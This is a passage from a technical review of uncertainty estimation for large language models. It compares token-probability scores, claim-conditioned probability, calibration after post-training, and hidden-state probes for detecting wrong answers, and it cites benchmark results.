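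Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues provide better evidence in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), where they marked answers with a model trained to compare meanings. They sorted the outputs of two models into seven groups by length, and TokenSAR and perplexity performed almost identically in every group. TokenSAR also made the top three in only 6% of Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparisons, even with the most favourable marking. Weighting tokens by importance is sensible, but deleting single tokens may be a poor way to find the important ones. Other researchers have tried different weights, such as each token's importance in answering the question, which *MARS* (2024) uses. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) selects tokens by following attention weights back from the answer.

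Duan and colleagues got a larger gain by comparing whole answers. They sampled five answers and increased each answer's probability according to how similar it was to the others and how probable those were. This resembles semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can each add some probability to the other. This method raised the average AUROC to 0.727, and adding the token weights didn't help here either (0.724).

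### Claim-conditioned probability

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with wording more directly. It checks whether the model's alternative tokens would have changed the claim, rather than estimating how much each token matters.

A program takes a token in the claim and replaces it with each of the model's most probable alternatives. A small language model then decides whether the new version supports the original claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The token's score is

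$$\text{CCP}_t = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives that support the claim}}{\text{probability of alternatives that support or contradict it}}$$

where the original token counts as supporting the claim. The claim's confidence is the product of these scores over its tokens.

If the alternative token at each choice of wording in the true sentence is a synonym, it supports the claim, so the score there is (0.6 + 0.4)/1 = 1. In the false sentence, any other year would contradict the claim, so the year scores 0.35. Even if the alternatives to every token with probability 0.95 contradicted the claim, the true sentence would score 0.66 and the false one 0.19.

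CCP also leaves out alternatives that neither support nor contradict the claim, which removes uncertainty about what to mention rather than whether the claim is true. Suppose that after "Marie Curie was born in", the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6, "1867" 0.3 and "1868" 0.1, and picks "1867". The raw probability of "1867" is low mainly because the model might have mentioned the place instead. CCP drops "Warsaw" and gives "1867" a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

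Vashurin and colleagues tested CCP on claims from biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims and labeled each one. Its labels matched human labels for 98% of a sample of 97 English claims and for 89% of the claims sampled in each of the other languages. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsupported claims.

| Model and language | CCP | Probability of the claim's tokens | Perplexity | P(True) |
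|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Yi, Chinese | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

CCP beats both token scores in every row, so removing doubt about wording and topic clearly helps. It needs no extra text from the main model, only the top alternatives at each step and many runs of the small model. But an AUROC of 0.74 is still modest, and CCP has no way to detect some of the errors it misses. If the main model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.95, CCP gives it about 0.95 too. The alternatives also come from the same prefix, so any false confidence produced by an earlier mistake also affects CCP.

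Another way to score a claim is to write a question that the claim answers and have the model give a short answer to it, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tried this with many uncertainty scores. If the model's new answer agreed with the claim, they used the uncertainty of that answer, and if not, they marked the claim as highly uncertain. This worked better than scoring the claim as a reply to the user's original question, and averaging over five questions per claim usually helped further. Most of the scores still did noticeably worse on these claims than on ordinary trivia questions.

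### The probability of the most likely answer

Aichberger and colleagues argue that the plain sum is a better score for a whole answer than is generally thought, provided it is computed for the most probable answer and not for a random sample. Their argument starts from scoring rules, which grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected grade by reporting the probabilities they believe.

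Each proper rule leads to its own measure of uncertainty. The logarithmic rule leads to entropy, which covers every possible answer and requires samples to estimate. The zero-one rule considers only the most probable answer, and leads to one minus that answer's probability. Finding the most probable answer exactly is also infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding. Taking the negative logarithm gives their score, G-NLL:

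$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln \max_{v} p(v \mid \text{prefix}_t)$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The theory shows that this is a legitimate measure of uncertainty, but not that it finds errors better than entropy does.

The practical argument for using the probability of the most likely text is that it is easier to estimate than the entropy. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and texts of four tokens, Aichberger and colleagues could list all 160,000 texts and compute both values exactly. Greedy decoding usually found a text whose probability was close to the highest, while estimates of the entropy still varied a lot even with several samples.

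On real models, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best method that used ten samples. G-NLL was the best method in 13 of 18 comparisons across six models and three sets of questions. This is impressive for a score that needs only one answer, but its AUROC varied widely and was only between 0.56 and 0.65 when the models answered in full sentences. G-NLL has the same difficulty with paraphrases as entropy over strings, which may explain these low scores. In the Paris example, if the most probable wording has a probability of 0.30, G-NLL is 1.20, but it is only 0.69 for a question with two contradictory answers at 0.5 each.

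Results also depend on how answers are marked. On the same short answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, G-NLL scored 0.82 when correctness was judged by word overlap and 0.73 when it was judged by a language model. In a later comparison by Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include all three developers of G-NLL, length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three more often when several judges marked the answers.

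Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, also found that the sum beat the average, with AUROCs of 0.715 and 0.646 over five models and three sets of questions. Their own method samples ten answers, keeps those above a probability threshold and uses only their probabilities to calculate a lower bound on the entropy. It reached 0.739, though they chose the probability threshold for each model and dataset using about 100 examples. They marked an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score passed 0.3, which would count "The capital of France is Paris" as wrong when the reference answer is "Paris". Length bias may therefore account for part of the sum's lead over the average.

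When a system samples its answers, the user may see a different answer from the greedy one, so the monitor has to generate a second answer to compute G-NLL. The score then reflects how uncertain the model is about the question rather than whether the displayed answer is right. Aichberger and colleagues found that using the probability of a sampled answer instead made detection worse.

### Where simple scores work

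Token probabilities work well when an answer is too short to be worded in many ways. Vashurin and colleagues' comparison by length shows that this advantage disappears quickly as answers get longer. The table uses the same kind of scale as the TAD evaluation in the previous section, where 0 means discarding answers at random and 1 means discarding the worst first. The method in the last row uses a small model to measure how well several sampled answers support each other.

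| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Mean entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| CCP | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

For the shortest outputs, which are mostly letters from multiple-choice questions, the probability of a single answer is the best score and takes almost no extra computation. For the longest outputs, agreement between samples is a much better score. The groups differ in task as well as length, so length alone may not explain the whole decline. But the pattern fits the two-sentence example, since longer texts contain more choices unrelated to correctness.

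It is less certain that the simple scores work well for machine translation. The source sentence fixes the content, so a low probability is less likely to reflect a choice of topic, but many wordings are still possible. For Mistral 7B, the simple scores were best when quality was measured by COMET, a model trained to rate translations. For Stable LM 2, a 12-billion-parameter model, a method that compares samples did better. When Vashurin and colleagues switched to AlignScore, which checks whether two texts agree in content, comparing samples was clearly best for both models. Another shared bias may partly explain this result, because the winning methods also use a model to check whether texts agree. Flores and colleagues' translation results, described earlier, were just as uneven.

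Token probabilities also work fairly well on problems with one final answer, even when the solution takes many steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Stable LM's solutions averaged well over a sentence. Mean entropy scored 0.45 on the scale above, perplexity 0.43 and sequence probability 0.35. Averaging over tokens probably helps here because a long solution isn't necessarily a bad one. For Mistral, CCP was the best method.

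A developer could sample many solutions, use such scores to discard those with the lowest confidence, and take a vote on the final answer among the rest. Votes are easy to count when the answer is one number, and the filter can improve the odds of a correct result without finding every mistake. Vashurin and colleagues' results support this only indirectly, because they ranked solutions to different problems. As with the pooled atoms in the previous section, a score may distinguish hard problems from easy ones without distinguishing good solutions from bad ones to the same problem.

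### Setting a threshold

A monitor also needs a threshold, and a threshold that works for one kind of question may fail for another. Bakman and colleagues tested this for 19 methods. They set thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share actually caught on trivia questions differed from that target. For the length-normalised log-probability of Llama 3 8B, the average gap was 3 percentage points when they set the threshold using other trivia questions and 10 points when they used mathematics problems. With a 10-point gap, a monitor meant to catch 80% of errors might catch only 70%, or catch 90% with many more false alarms. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was about 5 points in both cases.

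Users can also make the scores less reliable without meaning to. Typing mistakes and earlier conversation made little difference to most methods, but an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made several of them worse at detecting errors. In GPT-4o-mini, scores based on token probabilities worsened the most. Since many people write such instructions for style, a developer should set the threshold using the finished product's system prompt.

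Combining the scores helped more than choosing between them. Averaging all 19, after using 100 labelled examples to put them on a common scale, raised the result for GPT-4o-mini on trivia from 0.77 for the best single method to 0.83, again on the scale from 0 to 1. The common scale is essential. For Llama, taking the highest of the raw scores gave only 0.09, presumably because the method with the largest numbers dominated. Calculating all 19 scores would take a lot of computation, but the result suggests that token scores, which take little, can be useful alongside methods that compare samples.

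Combining probabilities is even harder when a model works as an agent, taking many actions to complete a task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and reports a confidence of 0.9 at each, and 90% of steps at every position are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. If the mistakes are independent, only 35% of runs are free of them, but if they all fall in the same tenth of runs, the figure is 90%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show formally that calibration at each step does not determine how often whole runs are free of mistakes, and found that errors in real runs were linked from step to step. In their experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

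## Why wrong text can receive high probability

Language models can give wrong text high probability because their initial training teaches them to predict text whether or not it is true. Softmax then discards the overall level of the scores it converts into probabilities, and post-training (any training after the initial stage) often makes the probabilities more extreme.

### Likely text and true text

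In initial training, the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 70 of 100 training documents say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false, and 30 say that it isn't. A model that gives the false version a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 at the deciding word. A model that gives it 0.1 is closer to the truth but has an average loss of 1.64. Training lowers the probability of the myth only where the prefix helps to predict the correct version, for example when it reads like an astronomy textbook.

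A model can also assign high probability to a detail that was absent from its training data. Suppose 90% of the players in a country's football league were born in that country. If the model has learned nothing about a particular player, its best prediction is to give that country a probability of 0.9. For one player in ten, this assigns high probability to a false birthplace.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same two possible explanations, memorised falsehoods and plausible fabrication, for confident errors on questions that a model can't answer correctly, but does not test them.

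### What softmax discards

The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12}+e^{11}+e^{10}} = \frac{e^{10}\,e^{2}}{e^{10}\,(e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0})} = 0.665$$

Softmax discards only the common level of the logits, which is one number per step. It preserves the differences between them, because the log-probabilities differ by exactly as much as the logits do. Doubling the first set to (4, 2, 0) therefore changes the result, raising the top probability to 0.87.

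Training does not guarantee that the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, measures evidence for a token. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged. A logit of 12 in one model may therefore correspond to a logit of 2 in another, and the value alone does not reliably show whether a token had strong support or was merely the best of a poor set.

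Within one model, the overall level of the logits could still be informative, because the network computes them from its hidden state, which may differ when the input is unfamiliar. Some detectors use raw logits for this reason, but only experiments can show whether the level tracks errors. Even if it does, a misconception repeated thousands of times in the training data may well produce logits as high as those of a well-known fact.

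### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models, which have had only the initial training on text, are often well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, a useful side effect of that training.

Their definition starts with a function $B$ that takes a question and an answer text and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The theory allows any such function, but in the experiments $B$ returned the answer's meaning, either by extracting the final number from a solution or by having another language model reduce the text to a short standard form. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts with that meaning, as in semantic entropy. The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely meaning, which was 0.95 in the Paris example. If the model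 is calibrated over meanings, then its most likely meaning is correct for 70% of the questions on which its semantic confidence is 0.7.

The explanation rests on the idea that miscalibration wastes loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every text with the top meaning by 0.643 and rescale, which moves the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and leaves the relative probabilities of the wordings alone. Whenever the top meaning is right, the reference text becomes less probable by a factor of 0.6/0.7. Otherwise it becomes more probable by a factor of 0.4/0.3. The average change in loss is

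$$-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} - 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = -0.023$$

so the model would have predicted the text better with the lower confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any function $B$, a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, would lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated exactly when such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

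The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that initial training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports this assumption by proving a weaker statement about families of networks, not about language models as developers train them.

Nakkiran and colleagues also have to explain when the adjustment is easy to learn, because a model writes one token at a time. To make an answer that means Paris less likely, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to end up meaning Paris. They prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had that estimate at every point in the answer. A slightly larger network could therefore represent the adjusted model, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

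A base model should therefore be calibrated over meanings if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, even if it can't identify the right answer. This prediction covers short answers and single sentences. It doesn't cover chain-of-thought answers, because the model often can't predict the result before writing out its reasoning. It also doesn't cover models after reinforcement learning or similar post-training, which doesn't minimise the same loss as base-model training.

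### Tests across four model families

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Google models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (school-level GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
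|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | One sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | No | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The first two rows are impressive, especially since even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated and more accurate models were no better calibrated. The other rows are a weaker test because the theory only implies that calibration isn't guaranteed in those cases.

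Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory more directly using base Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. They trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's own answers. The models whose distributions were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated, as the theory implies, though the test covered only one model family and one dataset.

Chain-of-thought answers are underconfident partly because of how semantic confidence is defined. If 60% of the sampled solutions to each problem reach the right number and the rest reach many different wrong ones, the most common answer is always right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. Reasoning improved calibration on the SALT benchmark, but that study scored the token probabilities of a single final answer.

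A comparison of three related Mistral models helps to show which part of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model. Developers trained the second to imitate example responses, using the same kind of loss as in initial training. They trained the third both to imitate such responses and to favour those that people preferred. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. This fits the theory well, although results from one family of models aren't conclusive.

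### How post-training changes the probabilities

Rewarding correct answers can make a model more confident than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a model is trained on many similar questions, each with two candidate answers, and the more promising one is right 60% of the time. If the model chooses that answer with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 1$, whereas the loss in initial training is lowest at $p = 0.6$. A model trained only on the reward would always give the more promising answer and still be wrong on 40% of the questions.

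In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a correctness reward and tracked its confidence, a score based on token probabilities, on competition mathematics problems. Average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36, even though the model also became more accurate.

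Under such a reward, a model that divides its probability among several correct texts scores as well as one that puts it all on a single correct text. The reward therefore doesn't favour keeping that variety, but they overstate the effect when they also argue that the best possible model puts all its probability on one text.

Recent open models show the drop in calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the wording of an answer can't interfere. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They ran the tuned versions with both plain prompts and the chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns. The table gives the expected calibration error over all four options.

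| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning raised the error by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. In all three families, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one. Outsiders can't run this test on OpenAI's most capable models because those models apparently don't return token probabilities.

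Tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models that wrote out a label for a user's request. Five of the tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models, and three were better. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.09. The three base models that improved started with errors between 0.17 and 0.40, so they had much more room to improve than the base models in the table.

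*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examines the first token of wrong answers. For each question, it adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer. When the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model split about half its probability between "Saint", "St" and "C", but the single most probable token was "Mos", at 0.31. Greedy decoding therefore started a wrong answer, because the right answer's larger total was split between wordings, and this kind of split also makes monitoring difficult.

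In nine tuned Qwen and Llama models, between 16% and 47% of the wrong answers had a total probability of at least 0.2 on tokens that could begin the right answer, and the share rose with model size. These figures overstate how often the models were close to being right, because in about 80% of these cases the model wrote a suitable first token and then continued wrongly, for example with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence of which Adam the model favoured.

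The results are clearer for the remaining cases, where the first token was already wrong. In the tuned models, the average probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In the base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Tuning therefore seems to increase the probability of wrong first tokens, especially in larger models. The exact trend for Qwen is less certain because its largest model belongs to an older generation than the others.

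### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer even when it answers a plainer version of the same question correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and in all five sampled answers. They then added an introduction that shouldn't affect the answer before each question, and kept the cases where the greedy answer became wrong.

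One introduction was written as if by a child who needed help with a school project. The other, which included a few deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. The second is a questionable choice because it says that Alice is the smarter of the two and that Bob, who answers, only needs to pass. A wrong answer is a reasonable prediction of what Bob would write, so some of these errors may come from a model continuing the story well.

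Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the actual answer (skipping openings such as "The answer is"), the gap between the two most probable tokens at that position, and semantic entropy. To separate certain from uncertain answers, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the total of certain errors and uncertain right answers. Even with this threshold, between 10% and 40% of the errors on questions that the model could answer correctly counted as certain.

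Many high-certainty errors occurred on the same questions under both introductions. With Llama on TriviaQA and the first-token measure, 27% of the questions that had such an error under at least one introduction had one under both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. High-certainty errors therefore depend on the question and are not just noise in the measure.

The follow-up, *HACK*, replaced these introductions with 56 more natural prompts. People checked that the prompts sounded realistic, which mostly addresses the concern about Bob. The range was almost the same, at 9% to 43%. The table gives the share of errors made with certainty by four of the models.

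| Measure and questions | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Llama, tuned | Gemma, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, TriviaQA | 18% | 22% | 27% | 25% |
| First token, Natural Questions | 40% | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11% | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20% | 31% | 20% | 24% |

Semantic entropy missed fewer errors than the first token's probability in six of the eight comparisons, but it missed at least a tenth of the errors in every comparison. Tuning had a mixed effect on the share of errors missed, partly because each model had its own threshold, but it raised the first-token probabilities. In the original study, about a fifth of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the tuned model.

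Sampling again with the same prompt won't expose such an error if the samples agree, and Chen and colleagues criticize all consistency methods for this weakness. Asking the plain question in a new session probably would expose it, since the study included only questions that the model had answered correctly all six times when asked in that form.

### Why calibration doesn't identify individual errors

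Calibration describes groups of answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Suppose such a model gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.95 and another 500 a confidence of 0.55. The first group contains 25 errors and the second 225. A monitor that flags everything in the second group catches 90% of the errors, but it also flags 275 correct answers. It can't separate the 25 errors in the first group from the 475 correct answers because they all have the same score. Across all 1,000 answers, confidence distinguishes errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.77.

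The group average can also hide a subject on which the model is nearly always wrong. The 25 confident errors might be spread evenly across subjects, or they might all come from 25 questions about common myths. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set in both cases, but in the second, a user who asks about myths always gets false answers with a confidence of 0.95.

For this reason, good calibration on TriviaQA doesn't contradict the Great Wall example. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only on questions that resemble the training data as a whole. They note that, under their theory, a model can be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed around common misconceptions.

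### Restoring calibration

Developers can make the reward depend on the model's confidence as well as its correctness. Under a Brier score, for example, the penalty is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If the model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is lowest when its confidence is 0.6. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models. A reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, while Brier-type rewards gave good calibration.

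Combining accuracy and calibration into one training objective can reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues found this with two earlier methods, and showed that for an overconfident model, changes that improve accuracy tend to worsen calibration. Their own method has the model state its confidence after its solution, and applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.13, and its accuracy was as high as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

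Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models output only a few confidence values, all high, and that this persists through reinforcement learning because the models rarely sample any others. Training the models first on examples with a wide range of confidence values improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers on 16 benchmarks.

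These last two methods train the model to write a number. They may be very useful to a reader, but a softmax monitor uses the token probabilities of the answer itself, and these methods give no reason to expect those to improve.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses training to change the distribution of a model's answers. The model answers each question eight times. Besides the usual reward for being right, each correct answer gets an extra reward that grows with the number of other answers that agree with it, and each wrong answer gets one that grows with the number that disagree. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris", and the model answers "Paris" three times and "Lyon" five times. Each "Lyon" differs from three of the other seven answers, so it gets 3/7 of the maximum extra reward. If the five wrong answers each named a different city,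 each would get the full amount. The model therefore learns to scatter its wrong answers, which makes them easier to detect by sampling.

The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with a confidence score computed from semantic entropy.

| Model | Calibration error before | Correctness reward only | Agreement reward added | AUROC before | Correctness reward only | Agreement reward added |
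|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The rise in AUROC is the more valuable result, because relabelling the scores could not have produced it. The rise was largest on the training dataset, where Llama's AUROC went from 0.71 to 0.91, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone, though Llama lost about four percentage points on the training dataset. The correctness reward alone hardly changed calibration in these models, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so how much reinforcement learning damages calibration probably depends on the task and the length of training.

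Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models gave an answer a higher P(True), by 0.16 on average, when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. Moving the answer into the user's turn before asking whether it was true reduced the calibration error by 0.10 and required no training. This is easy to do wherever the interface returns token probabilities, but it lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, and the researchers did not measure whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

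## Detectors trained on hidden states

A monitor can use the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes at each token, instead of the softmax output. A developer collects outputs marked as right or wrong and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart by their hidden states. Probes have clearly outperformed token entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy on long factual answers, but they often fail on data that differs from their training data.

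### What a hidden state can add

In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a hidden state is a list of about 4,000 numbers. The softmax probabilities are computed from the last layer's hidden state, so the full distribution over the vocabulary preserves most of what that state contains. A monitor that reduces the distribution to one number, such as its entropy, discards nearly all of that information.

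Earlier layers may also hold information that barely affects the next token. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the distribution after "Hartford" mostly reflects whether the sentence ends there or continues, which has little to do with whether Hartford is the right city. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found that probes on full-sentence answers often worked best in the middle layers. They suggest that the layers nearest the output mostly predict the next token, which in a long answer often depends on grammar or wording.

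The model computes the probability of "Hartford" before that word is part of its input. It computes the hidden states at "Hartford" one step later, so they can reflect how well the answer fits the question.

### Building a linear probe

The simplest probe is linear, and training one takes five steps.

1. The developer chooses a layer and a token position, such as a middle layer and the last token of the answer. Usually they try many combinations and keep the one that works best on examples set aside for this purpose.
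2. The model answers a large set of questions. A person, a program or another model marks each answer as right (0) or wrong (1), and the developer stores the chosen hidden state with its label.
3. Logistic regression fits one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant. It looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A penalty on large weights makes it harder for 4,000 weights to fit accidents of the training examples.
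4. For a new answer, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and applies the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

5. The developer sets a threshold on further labelled examples, for instance the score above which 10% of correct answers fall.

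Suppose a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ had only three numbers, and training produced the weights (0.1, −0.4, 1.2) and the constant −0.5. A correct answer with the hidden state (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) gets a sum of −1.7 and a score of 0.15. A wrong answer with (2.0, 0.5, 1.5) gets a sum of 1.3 and a score of 0.79. If the later layers did not use the third number, both states would lead to the same next-token distribution, and no softmax score from that step could separate them.

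A linear probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the billions the model already performs. But training only fits the probe's score to the labels in the training data, so the score may track any property that correlates with wrong answers there, such as topic or format, rather than falsehood itself.

### Probing for truth and for semantic entropy

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early detector of this kind, SAPLMA, by training a small neural network to predict from hidden states whether a statement was true. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated sentences. The network may have learned to recognise something like "true and contains no negation".

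Kossen and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each question, they stored a hidden state from the model's greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that kept the values within each group as close together as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires many sampled answers, but the finished probe needs only one, and nobody has to label answers as right or wrong.

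The probes predicted the group with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The highest values need some caution because they came from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that includes many yes/no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe can predict low entropy just from the type of question.

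Another experiment suggests that the probes also detect real uncertainty. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although its training data had included no such passages.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test and training questions came from the same datasets. On new datasets they did better, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues think that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Semantic entropy computed from samples still did better than the probes. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly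 would miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

### Which token to read

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden states at the end of the question or the end of the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried every layer and token in freely worded answers. They found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford", and used another language model to find these tokens. The table gives the AUROC for two tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

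| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, trivia | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the whole response | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit in the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

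Part of the gain comes from focusing on the answer tokens, which also improves the output-based scores. For Llama on trivia, scoring by the lowest logit in the answer tokens came within 0.04 of the best probe. The gap was much wider on Winobias, a test of how models interpret pronouns, where the logit scores were between 0.53 and 0.61 and the best probes reached 0.92 and 0.93.

The probe at the end of the question does surprisingly well even though it has no access to the answer. It can estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly, but it gives the same score to every answer the model might write to that question.

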